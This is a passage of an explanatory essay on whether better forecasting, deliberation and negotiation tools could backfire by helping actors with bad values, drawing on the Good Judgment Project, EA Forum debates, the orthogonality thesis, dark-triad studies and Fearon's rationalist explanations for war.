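# Whether better collective decision-making tools can backfire by empowering actors with bad values

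## What are collective decision-making tools, and what is the worry?

A collective decision-making tool is a method or system that helps a group form accurate beliefs, weigh options or agree on action. Juries and committees qualify, but the current debate is mostly about newer tools: forecasting platforms, prediction markets, shared statistical models, structured deliberation and software for negotiators. Hospitals, ministries and charities make serious mistakes because they misjudge the odds or cannot agree, so tools that help them do both better should do good. The worry is that the same tools could also help cartels, secret police and invading armies, whose misjudgments and infighting make everyone else safer.

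### The tools

They come in four rough kinds.

- Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets collect probabilities from many people about events with a checkable outcome. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe tournaments as open competitions that reveal which people, teams or algorithms give the more accurate probabilities on which topics. In a market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if the event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability.
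- Shared probabilistic models break a hard question into parts, let different people put a range on each part, and compute the range for the whole. Squiggle, a small programming language for such estimates, is the example that matters most here.
- Deliberation and mediation systems have people exchange reasons before they decide, often in a panel whose members the organisers draw by lot, like a jury. A mediator may also draft wording that both sides can accept, a job that software such as the Habermas Machine can now do. Deliberation does not require a democracy: it is notably popular in China, according to *Deliberation may improve decision making*.
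- Negotiation and verification aids help parties find terms that each prefers to no deal, and then check whether each is keeping to them. Arms inspections are the familiar case.

Tournaments, markets and shared models are epistemic tools, which help people work out what is true or likely. Negotiation and verification aids are coordination tools, which help parties find, make and keep agreements. Deliberation does some of both. The distinction matters because the two kinds of tool can do harm in different ways. A firm can profit from a better forecast of its rivals' prices without speaking to them. But it needs its rivals' cooperation to fix prices, and the customers who pay those prices have no say in the agreement.

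### The Good Judgment Project

The worry matters only if the tools work, and there is good experimental evidence that they do, at least for forecasting. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research wing of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at predicting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won each year by a wide margin.

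The project ran experiments inside the contest. In the first year, the team randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to different conditions (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Some got no training, some got about 45 minutes on imagining scenarios, and some got about 45 minutes on probability. The probability training taught people to start from how often similar events happen, average the estimates they could find, and watch for overconfidence. Within each training group, some people worked alone, some worked alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, and some worked in online teams of up to 25. In the second year, the researchers also put the 60 best performers from the first year, roughly the top 2%, in five teams of twelve "superforecasters".

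The measure was the Brier score, the sum of squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that then happens scores 0.02, and one who gives 90% to an event that does not happen scores 1.62. Always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions earns 0.5. The second-year averages, for questions that stayed open at least a month, were these:

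| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle weeks training alone cut the error by about 8%, teamwork alone by about 18%, and the two together by about 28%. Trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week, but the main effects appeared in both years. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) puts the gain from under an hour of training at 6 to 11% across all four years, a large gain for so little training. The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret because the researchers chose them for their record, so it reflects both talent and whatever the elite teams added. Their scores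 did not fall back towards the average in the second year, however, so the lead was not luck.

Then came the arithmetic of combining forecasts. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe the rule that worked best. Convert each probability to odds, take the geometric mean, and raise the result to a power *a* estimated from past data:

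combined odds = (geometric mean of the individual odds)^*a*

If everyone says 70%, the odds are 2.33 to 1. With *a* = 2, chosen only for illustration, the combined odds become 5.44 to 1, or about 84%. Pushing the forecast towards certainty makes sense when each person has different evidence, because the group then knows more than its average member. The rule also gave less weight to stale forecasts and more to people with good records. At best, it beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by 60%, though part of that margin probably came from better forecasters rather than from the rule itself.

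The contest measured accuracy, which is only one part of a good decision. Mellers and Tetlock's chapter describes how, in 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff put the chance of success at the Bay of Pigs, the planned invasion of Cuba, at roughly 30%. They told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", and Kennedy allegedly took this to mean that the odds were better. Giving him the number might have stopped the invasion. But if the chiefs' honest estimate had been 80%, giving him the number would have improved the reporting just as much, and he would have sent the troops in with more confidence.

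### AI forecasters in 2026

Superforecasters were scarce and slow, which limited who could use them. That limit is disappearing because AI systems have caught up with them on the kind of question used in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on its benchmark. The humans in that comparison made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute extrapolated from those forecasts. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that matching a frozen baseline is not the same as competing against live forecasters. The company sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is fair, and the institute lists the same problem among its caveats.

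The website Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and AIs the same questions in the same season. On 5 September 2026 an AI won its seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, so Metaculus also compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. In the latest results, the professionals led by 0.26 points a question, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935; Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20. Under the scoring formula in *FutureEval Spring Results*, a lead of 20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a lead of 0.26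 means about 0.25% less. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Some of what the Good Judgment Project learned about teams seems to apply to AI models too. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had three AI models read each other's forecasts and reasons and then revise their own. A standard measure of error fell by about 4% when the three were different models with the same information, but three copies of one model did not improve.

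Someone choosing a policy needs to know what will happen if they adopt it, compared with what will happen if they don't. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026) reports that AI systems did markedly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts thought they still trailed top superforecasters on these questions.

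Even so, forecasts have become much cheaper. According to the Hindustan Times article, a forecast from human superforecasters costs upwards of $10,000 and takes a week, while one from the startup FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Alexander paid $8 to ask whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 7%, a rival's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. At that price almost anybody can buy good forecasts, and buyers' reasons for wanting them differ. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of the forecasting firm Preseen, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are normally the quickest to buy. He expects the technology to do good but is also "a little bit scared", because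 Russia or China may have better systems.

### Aims, means and decision quality

A school fair can illustrate a few terms needed to state that fear precisely. Suppose some parents run a summer fair to pay for a playground. They value their children's happiness for its own sake, which makes it a terminal value. They want money, a council permit and a dry afternoon only because these lead to the playground, so those are instrumental values. After seeing a better weather forecast, they move the fair from a wet Saturday to a dry Sunday, and the takings double. Their decision quality has improved, meaning that their decisions now serve their own aims better, whatever those aims are.

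Now suppose the same parents spend the takings on lawyers to keep the children of a nearby housing estate out of the school. Their terminal value is the same and the forecast helped them just as much, but their value alignment is different. Value alignment is how far an actor's aims, as shown by its actions, agree with the wellbeing of everyone affected. If the excluded children lose more than the parents' own children gain, the parents' alignment is negative, which is what "an actor with bad values" means from here on. The committee members can fit this definition without being cruel, if they are indifferent to the other children or loyal only to their own group.

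The weather forecast was a value-neutral improvement. It raised decision quality without altering what the parents wanted and without selecting which parents got it.

### Drescher's question and Gooen's reply

Dawn Drescher stated this worry plainly on 13 December 2020, well before AI forecasters were any good. In *How might better collective decision-making backfire?*, Drescher asked whether working on such tools was a good goal at all. The post appeared on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. Drescher had just started a project, similar to Squiggle, to help groups build probabilistic models together, and wanted to look for hidden harms before putting in a lot of work. Drescher's hunch was that the goal was "about as robustly positive as it gets".

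Drescher asked specifically for cases where the tool works and the result is still worse. Cases where the tool fails are a separate problem. For instance, skilled people often cannot put what they know into words, so a model built from their words may miss the most valuable part of their knowledge, and a group that trusts the model may make worse decisions than before. A better tool would fix that problem, but it makes things worse when the user has bad values.

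Successful tools can also cause harm that has nothing to do with bad values. One contributor to the thread pointed out that when everyone can easily follow best practice, fewer people try the odd ideas that lead to the next best practice. Drescher described a game in which better prediction hurts the predictor. Two players each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each receives that many dollars if the numbers sum to 10 or less; otherwise neither gets anything. A human who knows that the opponent can foresee the move writes 9, and the opponent can do no better than write 1. Bad values create a different problem, in which the better-informed player gains and other people are harmed.

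Drescher discussed that case in an answer on "unscrupulous people", writing that a system that improves decisions is probably value-neutral, so people can use it for nefarious ends. Those people may even benefit from it more than others do. The ethical, legal and cooperative ways to reach a goal are a subset of all the ways to reach it, so someone willing to use any method should find the goal at least as easy to reach as someone who keeps to that subset. This is true with or without the tool, however. The tool can widen the gap only if it is good at finding or carrying out methods that are unethical, illegal or uncooperative.

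Another contributor, DonyChristie, argued that people commit their worst violence in groups that believe they are doing good, so a group with better beliefs and plans might just act more effectively against an outgroup it hates. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, suggested that a society with better coordination tools could use them to suppress moral change, such as the extension of moral concern to more kinds of beings. Drescher replied that the project aimed to improve accuracy, not coordination, but conceded that improving accuracy tends to improve coordination too. For example, programmers built version control and bug trackers to write better software, and these tools also made it easier for strangers to work together.

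Sempere also doubted that a tool is neutral when its owners are not, and gave the example of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders meant to give their money to effective causes. Drescher answered that the platform could be neutral even if the company was not. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury convicted its co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. This is a fair reason to judge an actor's values by its actions rather than its stated intentions.

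Ozzie Gooen, who created Squiggle, joined this exchange on 29 December 2020 with a comment of two short points. Gooen agreed that the work was "relatively value neutral", with two exceptions, and allowed that bad actors might still put better decision-making to bad use. The comment contains three claims:

- Better tools for deciding are roughly neutral about values: they help an actor pursue its aims, whether those aims are good or bad.
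- People with good values are often quicker to take up better tools, as effective altruists were with probabilistic estimates and the methods of superforecasters, and builders can push the tools further towards such people.
- Many of the things that actors value are instrumental, so better reasoning could change them and bring different actors' values some way together, though Gooen thought it unclear how far.

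## Does a better tool only amplify its user's aims?

Gooen claims that better tools are roughly neutral about values, because a forecast or a model helps an actor choose how to pursue its goals, and an actor can choose well whatever those goals are. A better tool should therefore make good actors more helpful and bad actors more harmful.

Lizka Vaintrob, then an intern at the think tank Rethink Priorities, took up this argument in 2021 after noticing that effective altruists used one name, "improving institutional decision-making", for two different projects. Value-neutral work, such as research on forecasting methods or a campaign for a better voting system, tries only to help institutions pursue whatever aims they have, as a better weather forecast does for the parents. Value-oriented work either helps only institutions whose aims are already good or tries to improve the aims themselves,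 for example by getting a government to weigh the interests of future generations.

Vaintrob thought it was clearer how value-oriented work would do good. A voting system that more faithfully turns voters' wishes into policy does good only if those wishes are decent, and voters may care too little about foreigners, animals or future people.

### From one actor to many

Vaintrob offered a rough formula for the good that an institution does:

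benefit = value alignment × decision quality × other factors

Vaintrob multiplied decision quality by alignment, picturing them as the width and height of a rectangle. Alignment can be negative, in which case the area counts as a loss. Better decisions therefore do a lot of good at a well-meaning institution that keeps making bad ones, but little or no good, or even harm, at a company that only wants to open giant factory farms.

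The formula handles one actor at a time, but anyone who publishes a tool affects many. Give each actor a power *p* (how much its decisions affect the world), an alignment *a* and a decision quality *q*, and add up the products:

W = Σ p·a·q

This sum is only an illustration built on Vaintrob's published formula, and nobody can measure its parts precisely. But it makes it easier to see what the neutrality argument leaves open. When a new tool arrives, W changes, to a first approximation, by

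ΔW ≈ Σ p·a·Δq + Σ p·q·Δa + Σ a·q·Δp

Here Δ means "the change in". The part that comes from better decisions, Σ p·a·Δq, splits again. With N actors,

Σ p·a·Δq = N × [mean(p·a) × mean(Δq) + cov(p·a, Δq)]

where cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. So the effect of a tool depends on four things:

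- The average actor's aims, mean(p·a), with powerful actors counting for more. If this average is positive, a general improvement in decisions helps.
- Who adopts the tool and gets the most out of it, cov(p·a, Δq). This is positive if the biggest gains go to powerful actors with good aims.
- Whether using the tool changes what actors want, Σ p·q·Δa.
- Who gains power, Σ a·q·Δp. An actor that decides better than its rivals may outgrow or outlast them.

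Vaintrob considered all four in some form. Vaintrob found it plausible that institutions have decent aims on average, but a few extremely harmful ones could outweigh the rest. Vaintrob also saw no clear reason why better decision-making would improve an institution's aims and doubted that good institutions adopt tools first. The effects on power seemed very hard to predict.

A purely value-neutral tool has no effect through who adopts it or by changing their aims. Leaving aside any shift in power, its effect is the average value of actors' aims multiplied by the average gain from using it. Such a tool can still do considerable good or harm, depending on whether that average value is above or below zero.

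### A hospital network, a trading firm and a cartel

Suppose there are only three actors. A hospital network has a power of 4 and an alignment of 0.5, a trading firm has a power of 6 and an alignment of 0.1, and a cartel has a power of 3 and an alignment of −0.6. Multiplying power by alignment gives 2 for the hospital network, 0.6 for the firm and −1.8 for the cartel. If a tool raises decision quality by 0.1 on average, its effect depends only on how the three actors share that gain.

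| Who gains most | Hospital network | Trading firm | Cartel | Change in W | Part due to average aims | Part due to uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.08 | +0.08 | 0 |
| Cartel | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.23 | +0.08 | −0.31 |
| Hospital network | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.34 | +0.08 | +0.26 |

Average uptake is the same in every row, so a developer who tracked only the total benefit to users would rate all three as equally successful. In this example, the effect of uptake is three or four times as large as the effect of average aims. If the hospital network and the firm gain equally, the total turns negative once the cartel gains only about 44% more than each of them.

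The other quantities can reverse the answer too. If the cartel's power were 6 instead of 3, equal gains for everyone would lower W by 0.10. But if the cartel's decision quality starts at 0.5 and using the tool softens its aims a little, from −0.6 to about −0.45, that softening would cancel the whole loss of 0.23 in the middle row, to a first approximation.

The approximation becomes inaccurate for large changes because the changes multiply each other. If the cartel's decision quality rises from 0.5 to 0.7, its harm grows by 0.36. If its better decisions also raise its power by a fifth, its harm grows by 0.61.

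### Power and actual aims

Ian David Moss, who had written or co-written several of the pieces that Vaintrob drew on, objected that the original picture used decision quality as a proxy for power. Denmark's government may make better decisions on average than the US government, but it is hard to argue that Denmark's decisions matter more. Moss thought that anyone choosing which institutions to help should consider the institutions' power at least as carefully as their alignment.

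Vaintrob replied that power belonged on a third axis, which would turn the rectangle into a box. The sum above already includes power as *p*, so this objection applies more to the drawing than to the argument. But Vaintrob worried that a separate axis would make power and decision quality look unrelated, and Moss agreed that they are related. Good decisions bring power in the long run, and Moss thought this link was stronger for companies and media organisations than for foundations and local governments. That seems right, because a company that keeps deciding badly loses its customers, while a foundation keeps its endowment. So even a tool that reaches every company equally could shift power towards the companies that use it best.

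Moss also asked which aims count. A typical private health insurer in the United States says it aims to improve the health of millions of patients, but Moss described such insurers as engaging in many predatory practices to enrich themselves. The question was whether an insurer that began to live up to its stated goal would have improved its decision quality or its alignment. Vaintrob answered alignment, because the aims that matter are the ones an institution acts on. By the same test, a finance company that wants only profit has good alignment if its pursuit of profit happens to benefit other people. This is the right test for judging tools, because a better statistical model could help an insurer find more claims it can profitably refuse, even if its stated goal is to improve patients' health.

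The test works less well for organisations that mean well and do harm by mistake. Vaintrob imagined an incompetent animal welfare group that turns the public against its own cause, and assigned it a negative decision quality. Persuading that group to care more about farmed animals would make things worse, because the public's irritation would spread to farmed animals too. But someone who infers the group's aims from its effects could just as easily conclude that it has bad values. Vaintrob conceded that the framework may not suit such organisations. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what the group would do if it learned the effects of its campaigns. A misguided group would stop, so an epistemic tool could help it a great deal, but the insurer presumably knows the effects of its actions already.

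### When the better predictor earns less

Better prediction usually raises its user's decision quality, as better tools have in every case so far, but the number game that Drescher described is an exception. Two players each ask for an amount of money, and both get nothing if their requests total more than $10. The player who can foresee the other's request ends up with $1, and the other gets $9.

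Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) credits the game to Slepnev and uses it to show a flaw in updateless decision theory. In this proposed account of ideal choice, an agent picks the best overall policy before considering its own observations. Soares and Fallenstein call the result "uncomfortable" because it seems wrong that greater predictive power should hurt an agent. They compare the human to a player who moves first.

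If neither player could foresee the other's number, both might well write 5. Perfect foresight in effect makes the predictor move second. The human's 9 is already fixed when the predictor chooses, so it takes $1 rather than nothing. The human only needs to know that the predictor predicts well, not how it works. Similarly, if a hospital network is known for excellent price forecasts, a supplier could plan a steep price rise, confident that the network will foresee it and budget for it.

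The predictor loses only because the human knows about its ability. If the human doesn't know and writes 4, the predictor writes 6 and does better than it would by guessing. A predictor that everyone knows about needs a way to refuse a small share. Drescher suggested that it could commit to writing 5 and announce this long before the game, so that a human who wrote 9 would get nothing. Gooen suggested adding some randomness, similar to the "madman theory", which holds that a leader gains by seeming irrational enough to carry out a threat.

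The game is a good objection to the idea that better forecasts always benefit their owner, but it is not evidence that tools favour either bad or good actors. The players share $10 whether they split it 9 and 1 or 5 and 5, so whatever the predictor loses, the other player gains. If the predictor is a cartel and the other player is one of its customers, the world is better off. But an actor can avoid the loss by hiding its tool, and a cartel is more used to hiding things than a public hospital is.

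### Do unscrupulous actors gain more?

Drescher argued that people without scruples have more methods to choose from, because ethical methods are only a subset of all methods. If this argument worked, it would make the covariance negative for almost any tool.

That is true, but it compares how well the two actors do, and the argument needs a comparison of how much each of them gains from the tool. Take two building firms that want the same kind of public contract. The honest firm's best option is a good bid, with an expected profit of $60,000. The dishonest firm can also bribe an official, which is worth $80,000 after allowing for the risk of prison. Here are three tools that one might sell them:

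- Software that improves bids raises the value of the honest route to $75,000. The honest firm gains $15,000. The dishonest firm still prefers the bribe and gains nothing.
- Stronger bidding software raises the honest route to $90,000. The honest firm gains $30,000. The dishonest firm gains $10,000, and it gets this by giving up bribery.
- Software that works out which officials take bribes raises the value of the bribe to $95,000. The dishonest firm gains $15,000 and the honest firm gains nothing.

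The dishonest firm has the larger set of options in every case, but it gains more only from the software for finding corrupt officials. So the subset argument doesn't show that a tool adds more value to a larger set of options.

A stronger version of the argument concerns tools that search through the options and pick the best one. Such a tool is worth more to an actor who has more options. Suppose that each option is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100, and that an actor without the tool picks blindly, for an average of 50. With the tool, a scrupulous actor who has three permitted options can expect 75, a gain of 25. An unscrupulous actor who also considers one forbidden option can expect 80, a gain of 30.

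This advantage shrinks quickly as the number of permitted options grows. With 30 permitted options and 10 forbidden ones, the expected values are 96.8 without the forbidden options and 97.6 with them, a difference of less than one point. The calculation also assumes that forbidden methods are on average as good as permitted ones. In some fields they will be much better, as theft is where money is unguarded. In others, the risk of punishment and the loss of trading partners make them much worse.

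Moss made the related point that institutions with bad aims have fewer ethical limits, which could help them gain influence at the expense of better ones. This argument has the same gap. It gives a reason to expect unscrupulous institutions to be more powerful than they would otherwise be, but a new tool adds to that advantage only if it makes unethical options more valuable.

### The orthogonality thesis

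The neutrality argument also assumes that an actor can get better at choosing means without coming to want better ends. The most general defence of this assumption is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any terminal values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He was writing about artificial minds, but most of the argument applies to any agent.

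Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is close to decision quality as defined here. An agent can search for the best plan for any goal, so in principle a brilliant planner might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some minor exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold complicated aims, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid and can modify itself may not stay intelligent for long.

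The obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out what is morally right, and that knowing this would make it want to act accordingly. David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an agent could learn every moral truth and still not care. But Bostrom does not rely on Hume, and gives three ways in which the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves:

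- The agent might have some other desire strong enough to override whatever its moral beliefs move it to do.
- The agent might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- It might be possible to build a system so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires, and still make it pursue any given goal.

Bostrom also discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to those that fall on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit argues that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man may be an excellent planner either way, and would book all his dental work for Tuesdays. Similarly, even if there are objective moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them,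 a superb planner might lack the faculty for understanding them.

A critic could reply that Bostrom's conclusion follows from his definition of intelligence. If intelligence means only skill at choosing means, it doesn't guarantee any particular ends. Someone who counts moral insight as part of intelligence need not accept that definition. This is a reasonable objection to the thesis as a claim about minds in general, but it matters less for decision-making tools, because the narrow definition fits what most of them do. A forecasting tournament uses Brier scores to reward accurate predictions about whether a coup will succeed, regardless of whether the forecasters want it to. The definition fits deliberation less well, since people who deliberate exchange reasons about ends as well as means. Experiments can test whether this changes what they want.

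A more serious limit is that the thesis concerns only what is possible. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent any goal one liked would be easy in practice. Stuart Armstrong's *Arguing Orthogonality, Published Form* defends a narrower version of the thesis but goes further towards practice. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist. He also argues that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they could build it with a very wide range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly. Even so, the thesis would be true if 99% of clever people were kind. It shows that better reasoning does not guarantee better aims, but not how often the two go together.

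### Intelligence and dark traits

Psychologists have compared people's scores on intelligence tests with their scores on the "dark triad" of personality traits: psychopathy (callousness, lack of remorse and a tendency to crime), Machiavellianism (cold manipulation without firm moral standards) and narcissism (feeling superior and wanting to dominate). All three involve indifference to other people's interests, so they are a reasonable proxy for bad values that come from malice or indifference. They are a poor proxy for harmful loyalty to one's own group, which can be strong even in a warm and modest person.

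O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, tested two opposite hypotheses. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that intelligent people are more likely to exploit others, perhaps because intelligence helps them avoid the consequences. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people turn to manipulation because they cannot succeed in more respectable ways. The researchers combined 48 samples with 10,313 people, leaving out prisoners and psychiatric patients, and found support for neither hypothesis. The average correlations between intelligence and the three Dark Triad traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy) ran from −0.05 to 0.03, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

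The larger review by Michels (2022), *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, found much the same in 143 studies, and it included offenders, whose absence might hide a link. Machiavellianism and narcissism each correlated with intelligence at about 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. For psychopathy the correlation was −0.075, across 34,253 people. At that strength, someone well above average in psychopathy (by one standard deviation) would score about one IQ point below average. This small link seems to come from the impulsive and law-breaking side of psychopathy. Superficial charm and the tendency to manipulate had no relation to intelligence.

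Michels found a stronger link in one analysis, which merged the raw data from seven studies with 966 people in all. The correlation between psychopathy and IQ was −0.32, which corresponds to almost five IQ points. Most of the seven studies had shown a correlation of only about −0.1 when analysed separately. Michels suggests that each study may have covered too narrow a range of people to reveal the full link. But merging can also create a correlation that is weak or absent within each group, if some groups have both higher psychopathy and lower IQ on average. Michels gives more weight to the main analysis of more than a hundred samples, which seems sensible. However, results varied a lot from study to study, and the research group Clearer Thinking found stronger links in its own data than the two reviews did and could not explain why.

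*Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023), the largest collection of such correlations, also contains a possible exception, this time in favour of kindness. After correcting for measurement error, it reports correlations with general mental ability of 0.01 for Machiavellianism and 0.03 for narcissism, but 0.26 for compassion. If the compassion result held up, capable people would be noticeably kinder than average, and bad actors would tend to be less capable.

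The figure probably should not carry much weight. It comes from 17 samples totalling 357,568 people, so one or two enormous samples must supply most of the data. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent* (2023), the same researchers warn that their largest study, Project Talent, affected some of the results, which tended to be weaker without it. They also found a slightly negative correlation (−0.07 across 42 samples) between compassion and fluid ability, the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems.

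All of these studies compare different people at one time, so they cannot show whether a person's values change when that person starts to reason better. An organisation's decisions also depend on its rules and incentives, not only on how clever its staff are. The studies are still evidence about how capable good and bad actors are to begin with. Without other information, one should assume that the cartel's managers are about as bright as the hospital network's, and about as able to learn a new forecasting tool.

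## Are most actors' aims good enough for better decisions to help?

A tool that helps every actor equally does good only if actors' aims are good on average, with powerful actors counting for more. In its guide *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours guesses that actors with truly malicious intentions are "just not that common". On this view, most harmful decisions happen because people misread the situation, fail to foresee the effects of their actions, or miss a deal that would have left everyone better off. The guide's examples include slow responses to early warnings about COVID-19 and wars that every side later regretted. Epistemic tools could reduce the mistakes and coordination tools could help people find the missed deals, so spreading both widely should prevent more harm than it causes.

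80,000 Hours presents this as a rule of thumb and doesn't count how many harmful decisions have each cause. It also acknowledges that some tools will be exceptions, and that in an extreme case a group could use better forecasts or negotiating aids to seize power.

### Malice and indifference

The guess about malice is plausible, but bad values don't require malice. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, agree that malice is not the main cause of many of the world's biggest problems, and mostly blame "incompetence, irrationality, indifference" and failures to coordinate. Better tools could plausibly help with all of these except indifference, since forecasting someone's suffering doesn't make anyone care about it.

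Suppose that a factory's waste does $3 million of damage a year to farms downstream, and that treating the waste would cost $1 million. Whether a tool helps depends on why the factory hasn't treated it:

- The managers don't know about the damage and would mind if they did. A better model of the river is enough.
- The managers know and don't care, but the farmers can bargain. If the farmers pay $2 million for treatment, each side ends up $1 million better off, however unfair that seems. A negotiation aid could help them find the deal.
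- The managers know and don't care, and the damage falls on fish or on people who will live there in fifty years. Nobody can make the managers an offer, and a better model may only help them dump more waste without breaking the law.

Nobody in this example wants to hurt anyone, so the optimistic case depends on more than malice being rare. Most victims must also be able to bargain, sue, vote or otherwise make their losses matter to the people who cause them.

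### Why governments fight wars they would rather avoid

War is the best example for the optimists, because both sides usually have a lot to lose and can usually talk to each other. 80,000 Hours cites *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), in which the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational governments ever fight when a settlement would spare both of them the losses of war.

His simplest example has two states dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each state (half of $100, minus $20), and both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if the whole stake is worth 1, state A wins with probability *p*, and war costs the two states *c*_A and *c*_B, then both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

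*p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B

The range of acceptable deals is as wide as the two costs added together. The result assumes that the states can divide whatever they are fighting over and that neither likes to gamble.

One reason they may miss the range is that each side knows things the other doesn't. If both states are certain of victory, each expects $80 from war, and no split of $100 can give both that much. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to lie. A weak state wants to look strong to get a better deal, and a strong one may want to hide its plans so that they still work.

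Fearon finds both kinds of concealment in real crises. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. German leaders discounted the warning because they expected Russia to make such threats whether or not it meant to fight. The German chancellor hid how strongly Germany backed Austria, so Britain may not have seen the need for a firm warning until late in the crisis.

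In 1904 Japan attacked Russia, whose leaders had been almost certain they could beat Japan and had refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff had put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence, but it could not easily convince Russia of its chances, because Russia would not have believed a boast and revealing the war plan would have ruined it.

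In 1904 Japan was better informed than Russia, and Japan started the war, which counts against the hope that better forecasts will prevent wars. Japan's knowledge could have kept the peace only if Russia had also had it. A private forecasting system for one general staff would not have achieved that, but a forecast that both governments trusted might have, as might an inspection system that revealed each side's strength but not its plans.

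### When both sides know the truth

Wars can also start when nobody is mistaken. Fearon calls the cause a commitment problem. There is a deal both sides would prefer to war, but at least one of them would later have a reason to break it, and no authority can enforce it.

In a simplified version of his model, two states divide $100 this year and another $100 next year. A war costs each side $20 and gives the winner all the money from then on. State B has a 70% chance of winning a war this year, but A is growing stronger, and B's chance will fall to 30% by next year.

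If B fights now, it can expect $120 (70% of $200, minus $20). If B waits, A can offer it at most the whole $100 this year. Next year B could expect only $10 from a war, so A will offer it about $10. Waiting is worth $110 at best, so B attacks. Yet both would do better if A gave B $70 each year. B would get $140 and A would get $60, compared with the $120 and $40 they can expect from war. The deal fails because A can't bind itself to pay the second $70.

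Better information wouldn't save this deal, and it could cause the war. If B wrongly believed its chances would still be 70% next year, it would expect to keep its bargaining power and have no reason to attack. A good forecast of its decline would give it a reason to attack now. Such wars may be common. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

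A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem, since each side may be tempted to attack despite any agreement. Fearon also considers disputes over things that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but doubts that they explain many wars. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are really commitment problems too.

Coordination tools can help more here than forecasts can. Inspectors can check whether A is keeping a promise to limit its army, and a negotiator might persuade A to give up some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon thinks a rising state may have reason to do this. But if inspectors find that A has cheated, B still needs some way to respond, and by then A may be the stronger side.

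Leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. This is a problem of values, and Fearon deliberately leaves it out of his analysis, though he considers it a very important cause of war in practice. If each leader in the $100 example feels only $2 of the $20 cost, the range of acceptable deals shrinks from $40 to $4, so a much smaller misjudgment is enough to start a war. If a leader actively wants to fight, there may be no deal that both sides would accept.

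Fearon's account partly supports the optimists. It explains how two governments that would both prefer peace can still make terrible decisions, and it identifies wars that shared, trusted information could prevent. It offers much less reason to think that better information for each government separately would prevent those wars.

### A few actors may do most of the harm

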